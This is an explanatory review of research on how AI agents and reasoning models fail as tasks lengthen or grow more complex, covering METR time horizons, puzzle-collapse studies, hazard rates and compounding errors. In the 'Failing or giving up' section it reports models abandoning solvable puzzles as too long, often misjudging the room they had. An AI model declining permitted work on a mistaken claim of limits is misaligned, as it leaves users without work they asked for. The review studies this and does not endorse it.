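A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length could mean that a model has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest. Repeated runs can show which is the case. METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, lie in between. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

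GPT-5 had the same result on all six attempts for about two-thirds of these tasks. If every attempt had been a coin toss, that would have happened only 3% of the time.

The pattern holds across METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian grouped attempts by model and task, then counted the groups in which every attempt had the same result. If attempts were independent and the fitted curve gave the right chance of success for each task, about 60% of the groups would have uniform results. The actual share was 83%. The expected share is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model.

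A particular model, then, either nearly always or almost never completes most individual tasks, so the gradual decline in success as tasks take humans longer does hide sharp boundaries. Different models largely find the same tasks hard. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models completed. But even after accounting for each task's general difficulty, Nguyen and Fithian had to allow for extra agreement between a model's repeated runs. One model seems able to complete some tasks that another of similar ability cannot, so even a perfect ranking of tasks by general difficulty would not show exactly where a given model fails.

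If GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on each of the mixed tasks, then after it succeeds once on a task in the 90-minute to three-hour range, a second attempt at the same task will succeed about 83% of the time. An attempt at a different task of similar length will succeed only half the time. Trying a model on the actual job is therefore much more informative than trying it on another job of the same size. Retrying after a failure also helps less than the 50% success rate suggests.

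It also counts against the idea that runs fail purely by chance. If the hazard rate were constant and the same for all tasks, a model would get mixed results on nearly every task close to its horizon.

### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which makes "80% horizon" ambiguous. Moss (2026) separates two definitions in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The typical horizon is the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task of that length.

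Suppose an imaginary model has a slope of 1 and a 50% horizon of four hours. A third of tasks are ten times easier than their length suggests, a third are as hard as expected, and a third are ten times harder. On one-hour tasks, the model's success rates in the three groups are 98%, 80% and 29%. The typical 80% horizon is therefore one hour, but the model's average success rate on these tasks is only 69%. The hard tasks lower the average much more than the easy ones raise it, because success can't exceed 100%. The average reaches 80% at 24 minutes, which is the marginal 80% horizon. At 50% success, both horizons are four hours.

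Moss found a far larger gap between typical and marginal horizons in METR's data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was about 21 minutes and the marginal one was about 50 seconds, while METR's published figure was 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons described typical tasks and were roughly ten times as long as what users would get.

METR staff disagreed in the comments. They pointed out that METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks, so the spread in difficulty already flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon. This makes the published figures closer to marginal horizons than to typical ones. For one leading model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes and his marginal horizon about 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss accepted that METR's figures were not typical horizons, but doubted that a curve could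 capture marginal horizons without modelling the differences between tasks.

A statistician who works with METR agreed that the marginal definition is right, but had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's marginal figures were so low because the analysis treated researchers' guesses at task length as real timings, which made tasks of equal length look more varied than they are. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had a human timing.

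The size of the gap is unsettled, but how abrupt failure seems depends on what someone knows about the job. If they know only how long it would take a person, success follows the marginal curve, which declines early and slowly. If they can also tell whether the job is unusually hard for its length, the curve stays high over a wider range and then drops more steeply.

### Measuring what a task demands

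Difficulty can also be measured by what a task requires instead of how long it takes. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rate 16,108 questions from 0 to "5 or more" on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention, and knowledge of the natural sciences. The model's ratings agreed well with those of five people. They then tested 15 language models, up to OpenAI's o1 from 2024. To isolate one demand at a time, they plotted success at each level of a scale using only questions rated no higher on any other scale.

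Success fell along an S-shaped curve as demands rose, but the steepness depended on the type of demand. Success fell steeply as questions required more searching and attention, or a greater ability to identify the limits of the model's knowledge. It fell gently as they required more knowledge of the social sciences.

Together, the scales predicted well which questions a model would get right. A simple predictor that used only a question's ratings reached an average AUROC of 0.84, and 0.75 on benchmarks that were new to it. Ratings like these could therefore recover part of the hidden order of difficulty that human working time misses.

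Predictability did not simply increase with ability. The AUROC was 0.79 for the weakest model, 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for o1.

The curves are less useful for comparing the slopes of weak and strong models. In the 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues, the best models still succeeded well above 0% of the time at level 5, the highest rating. To complete each curve, the researchers added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight. Much of the decline for the strongest models therefore comes from that assumption. The levels also can't be converted into hours, so these slopes can't be compared with METR's.

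### Workplace tasks

Success falls least steeply in Mertens and colleagues' study of job tasks, in which workers judged whether a model's answer was usable without edits. The slope was −0.27, meaning that the log-odds of success fell by 0.27 each time tasks became ten times as long. At that rate, success would fall from 80% to 50% only when tasks became more than 100,000 times as long, which is far beyond the range of the study. In METR's data, the same drop occurs when tasks become four to ten times as long.

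The study is also the most direct test of whether slopes change as models improve. Among leading models, the slope was nearly the same for those from 2023 and 2024 (−0.27) as for those from 2025 (−0.28), and the newer models did better by about the same amount at every length. The slope was steeper for models with more than 100 billion parameters (−0.32) than for smaller ones (−0.23). The larger models' advantage was greatest on short tasks and shrank on longer ones.

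This difference is statistically significant but small in practice. A tenfold increase in length lowers a large model's success rate from 60% to about 52%, and a small model's from 60% to about 54%.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that success falls off with task length about four times as steeply in METR's data as in their own. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed this gap. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length could flatten the curve in their own data, but to explain the gap, the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. Averaging over different models doesn't explain it either, because the curves for individual models were mostly just as flat.

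The form of the work is a more likely explanation than its subject matter, because the slope was still only −0.29 in computing and mathematical jobs. In the workplace study, each model received all the information it needed in one request and replied with at most 700 words. METR's agents had to carry out a series of actions in which a mistake could spoil everything that followed, and a program then checked the result. The workplace study therefore provides little evidence about how an agent copes with many dependent steps, even when the job would take a person a full day.

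### Models from late 2026

Few measurements of slope exist for the newest systems, but OpenAI's estimates for its research agents, given earlier, allow a rough calculation. In March 2026, the odds of success were half as high on tasks of four to eight hours as on tasks of two to four hours. In October, they were only 37% lower on the longer tasks. In METR's terms, the slope fell from about 1 to about 0.7. Success declined more gently in the stronger system, but this comparison uses only two ranges of task length, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

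The evidence on consistency is better. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in November 2026 on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from a folder of conflicting messages and bookings. Each model used several harnesses, the programs that let it read files and take actions, and attempted each task three times in every setting. The last column below is the chance that two further attempts both succeed, given that one attempt has succeeded.

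| Model | Success on one attempt | Success on all three | Two more successes after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 47.4% | 26.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% |

The stronger models were more likely to succeed again on tasks they had solved once. This is partly because they find more tasks easy. But Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent than Muse Wonder Full at almost the same success rate, so a higher success rate doesn't fully explain the difference.

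GPT-6 Astra failed all three attempts on about 25% of tasks and had mixed results on about 26%. Across all models and harnesses, the average share of mixed results was 33%, but it would have been over 70% if attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task. Repeating a task to see whether the outcome varies will therefore give no warning of about half or more of GPT-6 Astra's failures, because the other two attempts also fail. This applies only to whether attempts pass or fail, since the failed answers may still differ from one another.

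Koc and colleagues did not plot success against difficulty, so their results don't show how steeply success falls as tasks get harder. Their grading also affects how abrupt failure looks on each task. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement. On the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts had the right place, but only 152 passed. Most of the others failed only because they did not name the files behind the decision. When the AI judge repeatedly graded 40 unchanged answers, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail, so some of the mixed results may come from the judge.

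The harness, the program a model runs in, can matter as much as the task. In eight of nine attempts at the restaurant task with the Codex harness, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed only because it didn't name its sources. With OpenClaw, this happened in one of nine attempts.

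## Do reasoning models collapse past a complexity threshold?

METR's success curves average over many kinds of tasks, which can hide sharp boundaries. With a puzzle, a researcher can instead keep the rules fixed, raise one setting, such as the number of pieces, and see where a model starts to fail. Most of these experiments test reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length in writing before they answer.

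Since 2025, several studies have found that success on such puzzles falls to zero, or to the level of guessing, over a fairly narrow range of sizes. Stronger models usually solve larger puzzles before this happens. Most of the studies test too few sizes, or too few puzzles of each size, to show whether success also falls more steeply in stronger models.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known study came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles:

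- Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers on a line have to swap sides. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
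- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with close counterparts that answer without first writing out long reasoning. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

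The models also reasoned at greater length as the puzzles grew, but near the threshold, as accuracy approached zero, they began to reason less, even though they were mostly far below their output limits. This decline was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not move the threshold in either of the two puzzles where the researchers tried it. They concluded that these models have not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

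The number of moves did not predict which puzzles were hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

### Objections and replies

The first widely read rebuttal was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Lawsen (2025), who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiments.

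One objection was that the solutions were too long to write out. In one replication, models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. But a move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550. Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed well before the limit, and suggests that they misjudge how much room they have. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually comes early, around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks.

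A replication with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also suggests that output length is not the whole explanation. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked for only a few moves at a time, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, writing at length but often getting stuck in loops. However, Meyerson and colleagues' voting system, described earlier, solved 20 disks, so eight is not a limit for every system built on a language model.

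The objection about River Crossing was correct. Shojaee and colleagues originally included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution, and scored the models as failing them. They removed these puzzles in a revised version and pointed out that performance had mostly collapsed by three pairs anyway. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. Adding pairs therefore does not always make the puzzle harder, so a graph of success against the number of pairs can be misleading.

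Lawsen also objected to the scoring, which fails a whole solution for one wrong move, so even rare slips make long solutions fail. Shojaee and colleagues responded by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely next token, which removes random slips, and it still failed at eight disks. This test is weaker than it looks, because there is only one eight-disk puzzle and a model run this way gives practically the same answer each time, so it will nearly always pass or nearly always fail. With normal random sampling, R1 solved eight disks 18% of the time and collapsed at nine.

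The results also look different when models can write code. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks and reports very high accuracy, though from few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. That is a fair defence of their experiment, but for someone who gives an agent a code editor, what matters is where the model fails when it can use its tools, and on this puzzle that point is far beyond eight disks.

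### Failing or giving up

Some of the collapse comes from models abandoning puzzles. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks. It separated wrong answers from responses that abandoned the puzzle as too long or complex.

| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% |
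| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the two main models in the Apple study, refused almost all of the hardest puzzles. Models overestimated the length of their output by about 24% on average when their responses cited a lack of room, and otherwise underestimated it by 19%.

A model that gives up might have failed anyway, so these figures do not show how many puzzles it could have solved. However, training a model on successful reasoning without such complaints more than halved their rate. It also improved accuracy more than training on all correct solutions did, which suggests that some of the failures were avoidable.

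Giving up is better for users than producing a wrong solution because they can see the failure without checking the answer. The newer of Anthropic's two models gave up in a much smaller share of its failures than the older one did, so most of its failures were wrong solutions. The table does not show how often each model failed, so the newer model may still have produced fewer wrong solutions overall.

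### Graphs and proofs

Tower of Hanoi needs exponentially more moves as disks are added, which makes it an awkward test of reasoning. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses problems that grow more slowly. In its dataset, DeepRD, a model must find a path between two points in a network, given a list of one-way connections. The paper measures difficulty by "lookahead", roughly how many steps ahead a solver must search before it can tell which first step is right. Lookahead ranged from 2 to 800, and the starting point had 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches.

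o3-mini had scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 96% on an older benchmark of the same kind, but the problems in that benchmark had an average lookahead below two. On DeepRD, every model's accuracy fell abruptly to about zero. The reasoning models' accuracy dropped at a higher lookahead than the ordinary models' did, at around 100 to 200, or sooner when there were more branches. OpenAI's larger o3 model, tested on a small sample of problems with lookaheads of 300 and 512, scored 10% with two branches and zero with more.

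The researchers also turned each network into a list of facts about invented words and asked the models for only the next step of a proof. The reasoning models' accuracy collapsed earlier on this task, at a lookahead of roughly 16 to 32. Accuracy did not always fall to zero, because a model that guesses between two branches is right half the time. Someone checking only the answers would therefore still see many correct ones after the model had stopped finding the path.

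Output limits do not explain these drops. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached theirs, and they tended to write less as lookahead increased, as in the Apple study. The researchers read R1's reasoning for 20 hard problems on which it had wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked a connection it needed, then reasoned correctly from the incomplete information.

Accuracy also fell on long chains with no branches, where the model only has to find the next link. All the models were nearly perfect when the links appeared in the right order, so at least on chains, the difficulty came largely from finding the next link in a long, shuffled list.

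Most real problems fall below these thresholds. In a large knowledge graph drawn from Wikidata, a lookahead of 100 is at about the 99th percentile. A user who asked about random pairs of items would rarely encounter a problem beyond the threshold, and so would have little warning of it. Mathematical proofs are more likely to exceed the thresholds. In one collection, the median length was 16 lines and a quarter were longer than 32, although lines of proof are only a rough equivalent of lookahead.

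Rameshkumar and colleagues suspect that the models fail because the problems are more complex than those in their training data. If so, further training could move the threshold. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) uses a modified DeepRD to generate training problems because examples with very large lookahead are rare in real data.

DeepRD shows that a threshold exists and that reasoning models reach it at higher complexity than ordinary models do. It has only ten problems for each combination of lookahead and branches, so it provides much weaker evidence about which kind of model loses accuracy faster.

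### Newer models on nine puzzles

The thresholds above are for models from 2025 or earlier. The best source on newer models is *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* by Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), which includes OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Both companies have since released stronger models, including the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models that Koc and colleagues tested, so these results do not cover the strongest models available in late 2026.

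The study tested six models on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, at five or six levels of difficulty. A program checked every answer. The average pass rate fell most sharply between levels 3 and 4.

The threshold was generally higher for stronger models. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and handled level 5 or 6 on most puzzles, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke down between levels 1 and 3 on puzzles with many constraints or long plans. But the models' ranking varied by puzzle. On Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through level 4, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube. Nearly all the models failed at Sudoku from the first level.

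The evidence for an abrupt collapse is weaker than the evidence for a limit. Utsho and colleagues define the collapse threshold as the point where success falls fastest, but any curve that falls has such a point. Their complexity levels are also ranks chosen separately for each puzzle, so the steps between levels need not be equal. If level 4 is much harder than level 3, success will drop sharply between them even if it declines gradually as complexity increases.

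They also propose that performance should decline gradually if a model is genuinely reasoning step by step, and collapse suddenly if it is relying on familiar patterns. But they note that even a small chance of error at each step makes success fall quickly as solutions get longer. A model that followed a sound method with occasional slips could therefore collapse in the same way, so a steep drop alone cannot show which kind of reasoning a model uses.

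The study counts an answer as a "collapse" if it is incomplete or the checking program can't read it, and as a "fail" if it is well formed but wrong. Collapses made up nearly half of Kimi K2 Thinking's results but almost none of GPT-5 Pro's. Utsho and colleagues say that stronger models therefore fail more "gracefully". For a user without a checking program, the opposite may be true, because a well-formed wrong answer is harder to notice than a garbled one.

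### A shared limit in algebra

In the studies so far, stronger models generally solved harder problems than weaker ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found one setting in which stronger models did not. The study gave seven instruction-tuned models arithmetic and algebra problems and varied nine kinds of difficulty one at a time. One was the number of "branches", or small products to add up. For example, 3 × 2 + 6 × 5 has two branches.

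All seven models scored 100% with up to 12 branches and zero with 30 or more. Patil and colleagues put the collapse between 20 and 30 branches. Llama 3 8B failed in the same range as Qwen3 235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters. But the study tested only 20, 25 and 30 branches in that range, so it could have missed smaller differences between models.

This drop is so steep that the risk of error per branch must rise as the sums get longer. If the risk were constant, a model that succeeded 95% of the time with 12 branches would still succeed 88% of the time with 30.

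Patil and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' architecture, which has no dedicated store for many intermediate results. That explanation is open to doubt because the models were told to work step by step and could have written the results down. The models may also have failed so uniformly because of something the tests had in common, such as a cap on the length of answers. The result shows that an eight-billion-parameter model and one 30 times its size can share a limit, but current reasoning models may not share it, since the models tested, which include GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are old by late-2026 standards.

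The threshold did vary for other kinds of difficulty. When the researchers nested expressions, every model coped with four layers, but only Qwen3 235B solved any problems with eight, and it solved 17%. The study reports 50 problems per level, which can only give even percentages, so the 17% probably means that some levels used fewer.

### Does the drop get steeper?

The number of disks is a misleading scale for judging how steeply accuracy falls, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18% of the time. If it had the same small chance of error on every move, it would solve 81% of five-disk puzzles, 43% of seven-disk puzzles and 3% of nine-disk puzzles. With a true success rate of 3%, it would often fail all of 25 attempts. On a graph this would look like a collapse at nine disks, even though the chance of error on each move had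 not changed.

The Apple data don't fit a constant risk exactly. If the risk per move were the same in every puzzle, the first mistake would tend to come at about the same move however many disks there were. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks and sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12.

Patil and colleagues tested models on chained calculations, in which each step uses the previous result. GPT-4o Mini's accuracy fell from 100% on four-step problems to zero on five-step problems. Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3 declined over several added steps and still solved some nine-step problems. The models that could handle more steps therefore declined more gradually, both in the number of steps and as a ratio. This comparison is rough, covers only one kind of problem, and may rest on small samples.

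The most detailed measurements come from *A Model of Errors in Transformers* by Raju and Netrapalli (2026). They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, usually with 200 attempts at each length. They propose that small errors in a model's attention mechanism build up as the task gets longer, until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token.

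Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One, r, represents the amount of noise, and the other, q, represents how many different ways there are to go wrong. For a task of length c with q equal to 2, the formula becomes:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Accuracy stays close to 100% for short tasks and then falls quickly. A task on which accuracy is 20% is only 2.7 times as long as one on which it is 80%, compared with 7.2 times if the risk of error were constant. The formula matched most of the results well but failed completely on one task. Raju and Netrapalli offer it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses, since the same process operates before and after the drop.

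If the formula is right, a model can improve without its drop becoming steeper on a ratio scale. Cutting r to a quarter doubles the length at which the model reaches any given accuracy, so the curve moves outward with its shape unchanged, though on an absolute scale the drop becomes twice as wide. Only a change in q alters the shape. The ratio between the two lengths is 5.1 when q is 1 and 1.9 when q is 4, so a larger q means a steeper drop. The best-fitting q varies with the model and the prompt, so some models may well have steeper curves than others, but the formula doesn't require the stronger model to have the larger q.

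## Do agents break down partway through long tasks?

Agents sometimes break down after a long stretch of competent work. It is harder to tell whether the risk grows during a run. Researchers first looked for an answer in curves of success against task length, but those curves can't provide one. Experiments that score every step show that some kinds of mistake, but not others, become more likely late in a run. Larger models generally last longer, as do models that reason before they answer.

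### Rising and falling hazards

With a constant hazard rate, an agent that reaches its tenth hour of work is as likely to fail in that hour as it was in its first. The rate would fall over time if the start were riskiest, for example because most failures came from misunderstanding the job. It would rise if small mistakes accumulated, or if the agent lost track of its instructions as the record of its work grew.

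The Weibull curve covers all three cases. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the agent completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−(t/h)^k). The number k is the shape parameter. At k = 1 the formula reduces to the constant-hazard one. With k = 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the work done so far doubles, and with k = 2 it doubles. Here is what different shapes imply for an agent with a one-hour horizon:

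| Shape k | Hazard during the run | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 1 hour | Success at 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | Falls quickly | 66% | 50% | 31% |
| 0.6 | Falls | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | Constant | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| 2 | Rises | 96% | 50% | 0.002% |

An agent with a rising hazard therefore has a steep success curve. The agent in the last row reliably completes short tasks but almost always fails at tasks four times as long as its horizon.

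### A dispute about METR's data

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's results. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, which suggested that the hazard, the chance of failing at a given point after getting that far, falls as a task goes on. The shape parameters clustered around 0.6 and changed little as models improved. The improvement came from the scale parameter, which lowers the hazard by the same factor at every point in a run. For METR's human testers, the shape parameter was about 0.37.

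Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February because of this analysis, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. If hazard rates decline, agents should do better than that hypothesis predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. For an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon, a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6 reduces the length of task it can complete 99% of the time to about three seconds, from 52 seconds under a constant hazard. Ord cautioned that METR's S-shaped curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long, so nobody really knows how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time.

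Ord's 2025 paper had already warned, in the footnote mentioned earlier, that mixing easy and hard tasks could make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, turned that warning into a proof. A small example shows the idea. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of work on half of its tasks, and a 10% chance on the other half. These are its success rates:

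| | 1-hour tasks | 2-hour tasks | 3-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder half | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Easier half | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| All tasks | 70% | 53% | 43% | 36% |
| Apparent chance of failing in the last hour | 30% | 24% | 19% | 16% |

The apparent hazard in the bottom row nearly halves because easier tasks make up most of the successes at longer lengths, even though the agent's hazard on any given task never falls.

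The same overall success rates could come from an agent whose hazard rises as sharply as possible. Such an agent would work perfectly up to a fixed point on each task and then always fail. If that point came in the first hour on 30% of tasks, in the second on 17%, in the third on 10% and in the fourth on 7%, the agent would also succeed on 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks, 43% of three-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks.

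Zhao proved that this ambiguity is general. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 across tasks can come from any shape of 0.6 or more within individual tasks, including shapes well above 1. METR's curves have the same property, with their slope β in place of the shape. With more results of the same kind, we could estimate the curve more precisely, but the ambiguity would remain.

### What repeated runs add

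Running each task twice can distinguish the two imaginary agents. On two-hour tasks, the agent with constant hazards succeeds in both runs 36% of the time (the average of 25% squared and 81% squared). The agent with fixed breaking points succeeds in both 53% of the time, because its second run always ends the same way as its first.

The first agent's 36% is also its success rate in a single run on four-hour tasks, because with a constant hazard, two runs of two hours carry the same total risk as one run of four hours. Zhao's test relies on this equivalence. It measures how many times longer a task would have to be for one run to succeed as often as two runs of the original task both succeed. The hazard is constant if this factor is two, rising if it is smaller, and falling if it is larger. In the Weibull case the factor is 2^(1/k).

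Zhao applied the test to two public releases of METR's data and found no model with a statistically clear falling hazard in either. The older release includes five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes: o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For all five, the 95% interval indicated a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times.

The newer release has ten such models, with estimated shapes between about 1.3 and 2.8. For Claude Opus 4.6 the estimate was about 1.9, which would mean that the hazard nearly doubles each time the work done so far doubles. The main analysis found a clearly rising hazard for nine of the ten. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, not estimated ones, the rise was no longer clear for any of them.

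The conclusion also depends on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm:

- Repeated runs of a task have to be independent. If runs share a technical fault, they agree more often than they should, which looks like a rising hazard. Comparing runs launched at different times removes only faults confined to one batch.
- Tasks have to vary in difficulty by the same amount at every length, and METR's choice of which tasks to repeat must not disturb that.
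- A four-hour task has to behave like a two-hour task that carries on for two more hours.

The last assumption matters most for whether agents break down partway. Without it, Zhao's result could mean only that a job's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time the job takes a person. An agent might then struggle from the first minute of a long job. Random error in the human times, however, would tend to hide a rising hazard.

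Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher estimated shape parameters, which would be expected if the hazard rose more sharply in stronger models. Zhao does not interpret the trend because it could result from where METR's tasks fall on each model's curve. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the same task at several lengths.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

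Researchers can also follow a run step by step and see when it goes wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The instructions contained a dictionary that paired many common words with numbers. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

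All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best one in this test, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50%. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. Per-turn accuracy counted only new mistakes, so a total that was wrong because of an earlier mistake did not lower it.

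To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was still lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, so part of the decline came from the length of the record. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

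Greater size helped models stay accurate over many turns, but it didn't stop earlier errors from leading to more. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct, but they still made more mistakes after seeing wrong answers in it.

Reasoning before each answer removed the self-conditioning effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever their history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. They may have learned in training to aim for correct answers instead of plausible continuations. They also did not see their reasoning from earlier turns or refer back to their earlier answers. Most leading models now reason this way, so self-conditioning may affect them less than it affected the models in the main experiment.

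Two other remedies had mixed results. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only when the older turns no longer matter. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled the space available for text, and accuracy later collapsed more sharply than it had without them.

Self-conditioning begins only after an agent has made a mistake, so it cannot explain the first one. If a single error ruins the task, self-conditioning doesn't affect whether the agent succeeds. It matters when the agent could still recover, because it can turn one mistake into a breakdown.

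### Which part of the work fails first?

An overall error rate can hide that different parts of a job fail at different times. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had models keep a ledger for 400 steps and scored three parts separately. At each step the model numbered the record, added two integers and copied a code. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead.

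The main tests ran Qwen3 8B without thinking mode 20 times on each of two machines. The running number was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. Errors in the sums and codes stayed at around 0.4% per step on the first machine, although the data do not rule out a moderate rise. Only duplicate detection clearly got worse. On the first machine, the chance of a first error of this kind rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second.

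Both missed duplicates and false alarms contributed to the rise. Codes could reappear after a gap of 150 or 300 steps only late in the run, and on the first machine the model missed 28 of 160 such repeats in the second half. It missed repeats after 5 or 40 steps no more often in the second half than in the first. False alarms on the same machine increased from one in about 3,900 new codes to 39 in about 3,700, possibly because the model had more old codes to confuse with new ones. The experiment cannot separate the effects of time, the length of the record and the number of codes to remember. The same rise appeared when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, so self-conditioning is unlikely to be the whole cause, although this check is based on only a few errors.

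The running number was easy to disrupt. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs on both machines, though the text affected the sums and codes far less. A list of the codes seen so far reduced errors in spotting duplicates, but it also disrupted the running number, and the model typically lost count by about step 18.

Once the number was wrong, it usually stayed wrong. In another test, Serval added 10 to one number in the model's history, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the false value. A correct reminder before every record corrected the count within two steps. In the runs with repeated irrelevant text, a single reminder after the first error was much less effective. Of the 15 runs that lost count, five never recovered, and four recovered but lost count again later.

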